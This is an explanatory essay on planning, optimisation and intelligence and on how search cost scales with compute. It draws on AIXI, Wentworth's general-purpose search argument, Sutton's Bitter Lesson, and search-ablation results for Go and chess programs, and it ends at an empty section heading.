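# Planning, general-purpose optimisation and intelligence: how much they matter and how their difficulty scales with compute

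## What are planning and general-purpose optimisation, and how is their cost counted?

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by working out their consequences before acting. Optimisation is finding a good option among many, ideally the best, according to a stated measure of quality. An optimisation procedure is general-purpose if it can find good options under many different measures. Chess programs plan when they compare lines of play before moving, and haulage firms optimise when they assign parcels to vans. Both planning and optimisation use computation, and the amount usually grows with the size of the problem. How fast it grows, and how much extra computation improves the results, both matter for estimating how capable machines can become.

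### A delivery problem

A van is at a depot, and a parcel at a mill has to get to a harbour. A road connects each pair of places. The driver can drive to another place, load the parcel if it is where the van is, or unload it if it is in the van.

A *state* describes the parts of the situation that matter to the task, which here are where the van and the parcel are. The van can be in three places and the parcel in four (the same three, or inside the van), so there are 3 × 4 = 12 states. An *action* turns one state into another. The *goal* is a condition on states, here that the parcel is at the harbour, wherever the van ends up. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one that meets the goal. The shortest plan has four actions: drive to the mill, load, drive to the harbour, unload.

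In *2.1.1 Problem Formulation*, a section of his planning textbook, LaValle (2020) writes the same ingredients as a set of states X, a finite set of actions U(x) for each state x, a starting state, a set of goal states, and a transition function f, where x′ = f(x, u) is the state that results from taking action u in state x. He also warns against including irrelevant details in the state. For example, a robot crossing France does not need to track light bulbs in China. In the delivery problem, recording whether the depot's lamp is on would double the number of states from 12 to 24, and recording ten such lamps would raise it to 12,288.

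The transition function is a simple *world model*, a representation that predicts the result of an action. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) says a model is useful for planning because a program can query it about any state, in any order, and return to the same state repeatedly. A real driver can't return to an earlier state this way, and has to drive back after taking the wrong road.

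The *branching factor* is the number of actions available at each step. It is two when the van and the parcel are in different places, and three when the parcel is beside the van or inside it. The *planning horizon* is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. From the starting state there are 2 possible sequences of one action, 5 of two, 12 of three and 31 of four. Only one of the 31 delivers the parcel, and a planner with a horizon of three finds no way to deliver it. There are 80 sequences of five actions and 10,569 of ten, and each further step multiplies the count by about 2.7.

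Those 10,569 sequences only ever pass through the same 12 states, so a planner that remembers where it has been can skip nearly all of them. Memory helps less as the problem grows. With three places and p parcels there are 3 × 4^p states, which comes to about 3.1 million for ten parcels and 3.3 trillion for twenty. (Complexity theory, the study of how resource needs grow with problem size, makes this precise for the hardest cases.)

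*Search* means generating and comparing candidate actions, plans or solutions, and a *heuristic* is a quick estimate of how promising a state is, used to direct the search. One heuristic for the delivery problem counts the loadings and unloadings still to come: two at the start, one with the parcel aboard, none after delivery. With this heuristic, a planner with a horizon of only two can solve the problem. Of its 5 two-action sequences, only "drive to the mill, load" lowers the estimate, so the planner takes that one. It then compares 9 more and finds "drive to the harbour, unload". In total it has examined 14 short sequences instead of 31 longer ones. This reduction depends on the estimate being right, and a poor heuristic can misdirect the search.

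### Planning as optimisation

An optimisation problem consists of a set of options and an *objective*, a function that gives each option a score. Planning is an optimisation problem in which the options are sequences of actions, and the score of each sequence depends on where it leads and the resources it uses.

Suppose the depot is 20 minutes' drive from the mill and 20 from the harbour, while the direct road between mill and harbour takes 60. The four-action plan then takes 80 minutes of driving, while a five-action plan that carries the parcel back through the depot takes 60. The first is best if the objective is to minimise actions, and the second if it is to minimise driving time. A third plan, which makes an unnecessary trip to the harbour before fetching the parcel, takes 140 minutes. *Optimal planning* must return the best plan under the chosen objective. *Satisficing planning* accepts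 any valid plan, including the 140-minute one. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tests language models on satisficing planning.

A fixed sequence of actions is not enough when chance matters, such as when a road might be closed. The planner then has to choose among *policies*, rules that give an action for every state. Moerland and colleagues define the task as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return is a sum of rewards in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. If delivery earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the four-action plan has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729 and the five-action plan has a return of 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Control engineers tend to minimise a cost instead, which is the same problem with the sign changed.

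An optimiser is general-purpose if it takes its objective as an input. A program that stores the instruction "mill, then harbour" solves only one problem, whereas a program that takes in a starting state, a goal and a measure of cost, and then searches, will return the detour without being rewritten when its user switches the measure from actions to minutes. PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, also specifies the goal separately. One file lists the types of object and the possible actions, and another gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

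Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, calls programs of this kind *solvers*. They work without training on any problem that fits their type of model, but someone must first supply the model. A PDDL planner, for example, can handle parcels, lifts or stacks of blocks once someone has described the problem in PDDL.

### Planners and learned policies

A *learned policy* is a trained mapping from situation to action that runs without explicit search. For the delivery problem, it could be a table with nine entries, one for each state in which the parcel has not yet arrived. Building the table takes work, but afterwards each decision needs only a single lookup. A planner does its computing when it has to choose. According to Moerland and colleagues, planning typically produces a *local* solution, which covers some of the states and is stored only temporarily, whereas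 reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) produces a *global* one, which covers all states and remains stored.

If the customer now wants the parcel delivered to the depot, the planner needs only the new goal, but the table still gives the route to the harbour. A policy can take the destination as an input, but it then has to be trained on many destinations.

Geffner compares two programs that played Atari video games about equally well. DQN, a neural network, needed a great deal of data and training time but then chose its moves almost instantly. IW(1), a search procedure that keeps only situations containing something it has not seen before, needed no training but had to compute before each move, for about half a second in one version. Which approach takes less computation overall depends on how many problems the program will solve. If training takes T operations,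 planning takes p operations per problem and running the trained policy takes q per problem, then training takes less computation in total after T/(p − q) problems. With a million operations for training, a thousand per planned problem and one per problem for the trained policy, that point comes after about 1,000 problems.

Many systems both plan and learn. AlphaZero, which reached a world-class level in chess and Go by playing against itself, trains a neural network to guide a search and uses the search results to improve the network. Moerland and colleagues classify AlphaZero as reinforcement learning because the network stores a lasting solution, though they acknowledge that AlphaZero's use of a model would also qualify it as planning.

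Researchers in reinforcement learning also use the word "planning" in a wider sense. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to any extra computation that improves predictions or behaviour without further contact with the environment. This includes *background planning*, in which a program practises on its world model between interactions with the real environment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from *decision-time planning*, in which the program uses a model to find out which actions will turn out well from the current state. Only decision-time planning is planning in the sense of working out consequences before acting, since background planning is closer to a method of training.

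Training a neural network is also optimisation. The options are the possible settings of the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, and the objective is an error function that compares the network's outputs with the desired ones. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps, each chosen to reduce the error. This method is also general-purpose, because the engineer can supply any error function whose slope a computer can calculate. A learned policy may therefore be the product of an enormous amount of optimisation even if it does none when it runs.

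### Counting the cost

The natural unit for measuring a search program's computation is the number of positions (states) it examines. This count doesn't depend on the computer's speed, but it leaves out how much work each position takes. A program that evaluates positions with a large neural network may examine far fewer than one with a simpler evaluation method and still do more arithmetic. Counting operations, the individual additions and multiplications, lets us compare the total computation of both programs.

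Language models work in *tokens*, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and a model that reasons at length before answering produces more of them. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, used many more reasoning tokens when they replaced the meaningful names in a planning problem with random strings, and that it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

Money covers hardware and electricity as well, but prices change for reasons that have nothing to do with the difficulty of the problem.

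The choice of unit can decide the result of a comparison. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the best language model and the best conventional planner solved similar numbers of problems. The conventional planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors to run, and Corrêa and colleagues put the energy use of language models orders of magnitude above that of the planners. The two kinds of system cannot be compared by the number of positions they consider, because a language model does not produce a clear list of them.

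*Training compute* is the computation a developer uses once, to produce a model. *Test-time compute* is the computation used each time the model works on a problem. In a plain neural network with 10 billion weights, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a 10,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token, because it also involves calculating how to correct the weights. Training on a trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²² operations, as many as 300 million such answers. A developer can increase either kind of compute, and the gains may differ.

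*Returns to compute* are how much performance rises when compute increases by a given factor. The table shows four possible relations between compute and performance, each scaled so that performance is 1 when compute is 1.

| Relation | Performance at compute C | C = 10 | C = 100 | Effect of a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | C | 10 | 100 | multiplies performance by 10 |
| Power law (exponent 0.5) | C^0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | multiplies performance by 3.2 |
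| Logarithmic | 1 + log₁₀ C | 2 | 3 | adds 1 |
| Exponential | 2^(C − 1) | 512 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | multiplies performance by an ever larger factor |

The exponent of a power law makes a great difference. At 0.1 instead of 0.5, ten times the compute raises performance by only 26%.

The compute needed for planning usually grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. A planner with branching factor b that checks every sequence of h actions examines b^h sequences, so the horizon it can search grows with the logarithm of its compute. Ten times the compute adds 1/log₁₀ b steps, which is 2.3 steps at the delivery problem's growth rate of 2.7 and 0.7 of a step at a branching factor of 30. Heuristics and other shortcuts are meant to avoid this exponential growth.

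### The Elo scale

Studies of game-playing programs mostly report performance in Elo points, a scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. A player with a lead of D points has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The official conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, agrees at 200 points but has 0.92 at 400, because it descends from a slightly different curve.

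An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the probability of winning. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, used data from 7.7 million rated games. When the two players' ratings averaged about 2400 and White was rated 200 points higher, White won 69.3% of games, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%, for a score of 0.78. This is slightly above the 0.76 given by the formula, which ignores the advantage of moving first. Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents, so a rating of 2800 among computer programs may not represent the same strength as 2800 among people.

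Under this formula, the same returns to compute look different in Elo points, odds and expected score. The odds are the stronger side's expected score divided by the weaker side's, which equals 10^(D/400). If a program gained 200 points with every tenfold rise in compute, it would score 0.76 against its original version with ten times the compute, 0.91 with a hundred times and 0.97 with a thousand times. Its Elo rating would rise logarithmically with compute, with equal gains at each step. Its odds would follow a power law with exponent 0.5, growing 3.2-fold at each step. Its expected score would rise by less and less, since it cannot exceed 1.

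## Why do many researchers place planning and optimisation at the centre of intelligence?

Researchers who put planning at the centre of intelligence may be making any of three claims. The first is that planning is *sufficient*, so a good enough planner would be intelligent whatever else it lacked. The second is that planning is *necessary*, so a system that never planned could not be intelligent. The third, weaker claim is that planning *distinguishes the highest levels* of intelligence, even if most competent behaviour does not involve it. People make the same claims about general-purpose optimisation, and evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the others.

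### Heuristic search

In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed that intelligent systems solve problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes a test. They called this the *heuristic search hypothesis*. On this account, stating a problem means supplying the test and a way to generate candidates. In chess the test is easy, because anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. But nobody has a method that generates only winning moves, so players must generate plausible ones and compare them.

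Newell and Simon argued that real systems need heuristics because their limited computation lets them check only a few candidate solutions. They identified a system's intelligence with choosing well what to do next, which is possible only if the problem has some pattern. If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no system could do better than another except by luck.

Newell and Simon gave the example of solving a simple equation, such as 5x + 3 = 2x + 15. One could try numbers in turn, but someone who knows algebra subtracts 2x and then 3 from both sides, divides by 3 and gets x = 4 without backtracking. Newell and Simon still counted this as search, with a branching factor of one. They concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence, since knowledge makes most search unnecessary.

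One objection is that intelligence is mainly a large stock of learned heuristics. Some of the evidence for this comes from Newell and Simon themselves. Chess programs of their day sometimes generated a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon estimated that a master recognises around 50,000 board patterns. If recognition accounts for nearly all of a master's skill, search may be little more than a fallback.

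Newell and Simon argued that a problem solver searches when it lacks the knowledge to solve a problem directly. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But the missing corners have the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. Newell and Simon suggested that a person who sees this has still searched, but among ways of representing the problem rather than arrangements of dominoes. They admitted that little was known about how such a search would work.

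The hypothesis is hard to refute in this broad form because even going straight to the answer counts as search with one branch. Researchers can test the narrower claim that skilled performance depends on comparing alternatives before acting by removing the search from a system and measuring how much worse it performs.

### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence by results. An intelligent agent, in their definition, can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a numerical reward. Their measure of an agent π is

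Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts 1/1,024 as much. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

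Planning matters in environments where taking the best immediate reward leads to a low total reward. Consider, for example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide. In cycle k, it can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. In the cycle after climbing, it slides down and earns 16 times what resting would earn in that cycle. An agent that considers only the next reward rests forever and collects 1/16 in total. An agent that considers the next two rewards alternates between climbing and sliding, and collects 1/3.

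The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, constructed it from two earlier theories. Sequential decision theory tells an agent how to act when it knows the probabilities of what may happen. Solomonoff induction supplies those probabilities when it doesn't, by considering every program that could have produced the observations so far and giving shorter programs more weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI's choice of action in cycle k as

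aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The round brackets after each "max" and Σ show whether it ranges over actions a, observations o with rewards r, or programs q. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers every program q that would turn the agent's actions into exactly this history of observations and rewards, and it gives the weight of one possible future. Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The square bracket contains the reward from that future between now and the final cycle m. Each remaining Σ averages over what the environment might do, and each "max" picks the agent's best action.

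Averaging and maximising alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Suppose a driver going to a harbour can take a road that always needs 60 minutes, or drive 10 minutes to a junction and see whether a bridge is open. If it is, the harbour is 10 minutes further on, and if it isn't, a detour takes 70. With even odds, the junction route averages 10 + (10 + 70)/2 = 50 minutes, which is 10 minutes less than the first road. A driver who had to fix every turn in advance could not choose between the bridge and the detour after seeing whether the bridge was open.

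AIXI does the same calculation for its whole lifetime. With only two actions and two possible perceptions in each cycle, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible futures after ten cycles, and AIXI has to weigh each one using every program that could produce it. No computer can do this. Hutter says AIXI is only *limit-computable*, meaning that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but nothing would signal that they had settled. Researchers have built approximations, including MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

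AIXI is the best case for the claim that planning is sufficient for intelligence, but Hutter names learning as its other key element, since the agent must discover what kind of world it is in. Legg and Hutter show how little planning may achieve without learning. They compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. The simple program never looks beyond the next reward, yet it scores higher on their measure because it picks up basic regularities in a great many environments, while Deep Blue's deep search works only in chess.

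The measure also doesn't require planning, because it depends only on behaviour. An agent that looked up every action in a table would score as high as a planner that chose the same actions. Legg and Hutter accept this, and say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Such a table is logically possible, though probably far too large to build.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in *Universal Intelligence*. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and Legg and Hutter concede that a different language can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents but have no full solution. The dispute matters less for planning, because with different weights the ideal agent would expect different futures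 but would still choose actions by comparing the futures it expects.

### Intelligence per unit of resources

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the amount of computation used out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if limits on computation are unavoidable, mentioning them adds nothing, and if someone found a way round them, the resulting machines would still be intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

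Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, took the opposite view in 2008, defining intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. To optimise, in his sense, is to steer the future into a small set of preferred outcomes, and he measures in bits how small that set is. "Across domains" distinguishes people, who can learn to build both hives and dams, from bees and beavers, which each build only one. Efficiency is the amount of optimisation divided by the resources used. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because it needed vast numbers of generations to produce its designs.

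His follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, draws on 71 definitions of intelligence that Legg had collected. One is by the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who define intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks like an immense search space. This is close to Newell and Simon's view that intelligence is needed only because resources are limited.

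If intelligence is defined as ability divided by resources, a phone that plays decent amateur chess on a few watts could count as more intelligent than a supercomputer that beats every human. Time, memory and training data also have no natural common unit, so they are hard to combine into a single divisor. Treating ability and resources as separate quantities avoids both problems and lets researchers ask how fast ability grows with resources.

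Yudkowsky's definition also allows for optimisation without planning. Evolution, for example, produced eyes and wings without predicting anything. This was possible because there were an immense number of trials and a failed design eliminated only some of the organisms.

### Behaviour without plans

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, treats planning as a requirement for human-level AI. In the design he published in 2022, a system learns a world model and uses it to choose actions. It proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the outcome, scores it with a cost function, and adjusts the sequence until the cost is low. A learned policy handles familiar situations, and with practice, behaviour that first required planning can become part of that policy. When LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company, he said he wanted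 its systems to understand the physical world, have lasting memory, reason, and plan complex sequences of actions.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, had rejected this kind of design in the 1980s. His robots had no central world model and made no plans. They ran several simple layers of control at once, each connecting sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, roamed the offices picking up empty drinks cans. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings has little need to predict them. He also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that see and move well than to get from those animals to human reasoning, and inferred that seeing and moving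 are harder to develop than reasoning.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in 1991 that this works as long as the senses supply what the creature needs to know. They often don't. Someone who buys food on Thursday for a dinner on Saturday is responding to an event that no sensor can detect. Prediction also matters when mistakes are permanent. For example, a mountaineer who takes the wrong route may not be able to turn back.

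Kirsh's reply is incomplete, because a system can take account of the future without predicting it at the moment of decision. In the playground slide example, which Legg and Hutter use to show that an agent must plan ahead, an agent that has climbed a few times by chance can record how much reward tends to follow in the long run. The rule "at the bottom, climb" is then enough. Repeated experience can replace foresight wherever the same situation keeps coming back and early failures are tolerable.

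Brooks's robots are therefore good evidence that competent behaviour does not require planning. They are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks where the first attempt counts, such as designing a new type of bridge, and LeCun's requirement is most plausible for those tasks.

### Why training might produce a planner

A developer may end up with a planning system without designing one. John Wentworth (2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that training on varied tasks should tend to produce general-purpose search.

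Wentworth begins with a colleague who, within a couple of years, had built a prototype office, dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and written moderation rules for a website. Many of these were one-off jobs, so people can evidently work out how to reach an unfamiliar goal. He calls the planning part of this ability *general-purpose search*, meaning any process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for it. The term covers more than comparing candidate plans, because it doesn't specify how the process finds the plan. Oliver Sourbut, another researcher, objected in a comment that the definition seems to include matrix inversion, which solves a class of curve-fitting problems by formula.

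Such a process is *retargetable*, since it takes its goal as an input. Retargeting is useful even to a system with only one final goal, because big problems break down into smaller ones. For example, a planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A retargetable planner can call itself to solve each smaller problem.

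Splitting a plan at a halfway point can greatly reduce the search. With three choices at each step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps. A planner that knows a good halfway point can instead search two stretches of 10 steps, each with 59,049 sequences. The first stretch ends at the halfway point, so a planner that could only aim for Seattle would be no use for it.

Efficient planning also needs heuristics, which seem to make it less general, since a heuristic for finding roads is useless for moderating a website. Wentworth gives two answers. First, there are general methods for producing heuristics, such as ignoring some of a problem's constraints and solving what is left. Second, heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a helpful guide to driving between almost any two cities, though a bad one in some mazes. Someone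 with a crowded diary does well to look for a free slot first, whether planning a holiday, a meeting or a trip to the shops. An environment imposes the same few constraints on most goals pursued in it, so a system can learn heuristics once and reuse them for new goals.

In the last step, Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions, because a solution that needs fewer of a network's weights leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. For example, a map with 1,000 places has 999,000 pairs of start and destination. A system could store a route for each pair, or store the map and one method for finding routes. Wentworth expects training to find the method if the tasks vary enough and the network can run it.

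This argument answers the view that intelligence is a large stock of heuristics by claiming that a stock covering enough situations would take up too much room. Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training does not select for internal search, disputed the point about compactness in the comments. If training favoured compact solutions, he wrote, it should be possible to compress GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice he saw compression by a factor of about 2 before performance collapsed. Later models have weakened this evidence. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion weights, beat GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks its developers tried. LLaMA was a new model trained on more text, not a compressed GPT-3, but its results suggest that most of GPT-3's weights were not essential to its abilities.

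Vendrov also thought that recursion would favour search only in networks that can feed results back into themselves. The transformer, the standard design for language models, does not do this within a single pass. Language models that reason at length before answering partly overcome this limit, because they read their own earlier output and can use the solution to one subproblem in solving the next. Even in 2022, Vendrov said that Wentworth's points about general ways of producing heuristics had moved him substantially towards expecting search to emerge.

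Thane Ruthenis added an argument that does not depend on compactness. Agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they cannot have memorised a response, and some failures are fatal, so they are under direct pressure to be able to solve new problems. The strength of this pressure depends on how new the problems are. In a narrow or repetitive environment, separate heuristics may be smaller and faster than a planner.

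### Methods that keep using more computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that computation keeps getting cheaper and that, in the history of AI, methods able to use more of it have repeatedly overtaken methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

His first case is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a machine relying on massive search beat Garry Kasparov. In 1976, Newell and Simon had called brute-force search a much less promising direction for chess than it had once seemed. About twenty years after Kasparov's defeat, the same thing happened in Go, with a machine that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge about words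 and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for detecting edges and other features.

Of Sutton's examples, only chess and Go are evidence for planning, because he credits the progress in speech and vision to statistics and learning. Both games are also unusually easy to plan in, since their rules provide a perfect world model without any learning. His history is good evidence for general methods over built-in knowledge, but weaker evidence that search distinguishes the most capable systems in fields where nobody can write down the rules.

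Geffner contrasts solvers, such as planners, with *learners*, programs that acquire their behaviour from data. Some psychologists distinguish two systems in the human mind, and he compares learners to System 1, which is fast, opaque and inflexible, and solvers to System 2, which is slow, transparent and general.

He illustrates the generality of planners with a task that does not look like planning. An observer sees someone move up twice on a grid and wants to know which of several targets they are heading for. For each target, a planner can compute the shortest route that includes those two moves and the shortest that does not. If the moves would be a long detour on the way to a target, the person is probably not going there. The same program can do this in any domain described to it.

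Geffner concluded that robust and general intelligence requires both solvers, such as planners, and learners. Solvers need models, and their running time can explode as problems grow. Learners, as he saw them in 2018, could handle new problems only after experience with related ones. The division has since become less sharp. The language model that matched the best conventional planner in tests by Corrêa and colleagues was produced by learning, but it computes at length on each problem, as a solver does.

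### Culture and human ability

If planning distinguishes the highest levels of intelligence, it should help explain why humans can do so much more than other animals. But the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of the difference to culture. In his account, people succeed mainly by copying skills and knowledge built up over generations, often without understanding why they work.

One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide compounds. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but leaves enough poison to cause illness years later. People who follow the tradition stay healthy, while someone who reasoned from what they could observe might well save time by dropping the steps that seem useless.

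Experiments with young children also suggest that humans start with a special talent for learning from others. Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2007 that two-and-a-half-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees in tests involving space, quantities and causes, but much better in tests of social learning. Adults may still plan better than chimpanzees, because children of that age have most of their mental development ahead of them.

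The manioc example can also be read as a case of planning with a wrong world model. The person who drops the extra steps believes that food that tastes fine is safe, and a planner that knew about slow cyanide poisoning would keep the steps. On this reading, people plan with models and heuristics that culture provides, and a planner without them would often do badly. The recipe itself may have come from a kind of optimisation without foresight, in which people tried variations and copied households that did well.

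How much planning explains therefore depends on who is being compared. Inherited knowledge probably accounts for most of the difference between what a modern engineer and a prehistoric hunter can build. It accounts for much less of the difference between two engineers with the same training, where skill at working out a new design may be decisive.

AlphaZero started with only the rules of its games, and it shows that a system can reach the top of a field without drawing on human tradition. But it could play millions of games and see each result immediately. People who eat badly prepared manioc may not learn for years that it has harmed them, and an inherited recipe is most valuable when feedback is that slow.

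## How much skilled behaviour depends on looking ahead?

Researchers can measure how much a skill depends on looking ahead by switching off a program's search, shortening it or using it only during training. Board games suit these experiments because Elo ratings make it easy to measure how much playing strength drops.

### Go

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. These outputs guide a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly simulates possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and, at every step, follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average estimate of the positions reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for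 the move and N is the number of times the search has tried that move. The bonus shrinks with each try, so the search eventually explores less-tried moves. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After many simulations, the program favours the moves it has tried most often.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* compared the full program, which searched for five seconds per move, with the network alone, which played whichever move it gave the highest probability. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185 and the network 3,055. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network would score about one point in 200,000 games. That figure is an extrapolation, since the ratings come from a tournament that included programs of intermediate strength. The network was still a strong player,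 rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the search program that beat the European champion in 2015.

The gap of 2,130 points measures what search adds during play, but search also shaped the network during training. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every training move and adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search preferred, so the network stores some of the results of earlier searches. The original AlphaGo was not trained this way, and *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) puts its strength without search at about 2,200, some 850 points below AlphaGo Zero's network. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each raised the program's rating by about 600 points when the training data was held fixed, so design alone could explain the difference.

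With a good network, even a small search makes a Go program much stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the network of KataGo, a later Go program, plays like a weak professional without search, with a rating of about 2,738 on a scale for human players. Eight simulations per move add about 325 points to that rating, and 512 add 1,762, which puts KataGo over 600 points above the best human. A Go player often has more than 200 legal moves, so 512 simulations could not cover even every two-move sequence. The search works because the network directs it to the few moves worth examining.

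The exact search method seems to matter less. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) compared a network alone with several search methods on the board game Hex, each using 800 simulations per move. All the search methods clearly beat the network. Tree search was only about 20 points stronger on average than a method that stores no tree and instead adjusts its move probabilities as it simulates.

### Chess without search

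In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to replace search in chess with a single network. They took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one machine about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

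The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). Memorisation cannot explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But the transformer's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. People and programs rarely play each other on the site, so the two ratings may not be comparable. The transformer also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people.

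A separate tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. Each pair of programs played 400 games.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The policy network proposes moves and the value network rates positions. To choose a move, the value network has to rate the position after each legal move, so the middle column already includes one step of lookahead. Further search adds 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. These gains are smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, but AlphaGo Zero could run thousands of simulations in its five seconds, and frequent draws in chess keep ratings closer together.

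In the same tournament, the transformer scored 2299 and its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move, scored 2711. The transformer had particular trouble finishing games from winning positions. When several moves all looked nearly certain to win, it could switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues show a position in which a smaller version of the network missed a checkmate in three moves and started on one in five. They worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose whenever the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so the program that played on Lichess had a little help from search.

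Networks without search have improved since then. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy network. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. These ratings come from a list for computer programs and are not comparable with Lichess ratings. Networks can evidently beat nearly all human players at fast chess without explicit search, though those that do learned from the results of a very large amount of search.

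### Planning during training and during use

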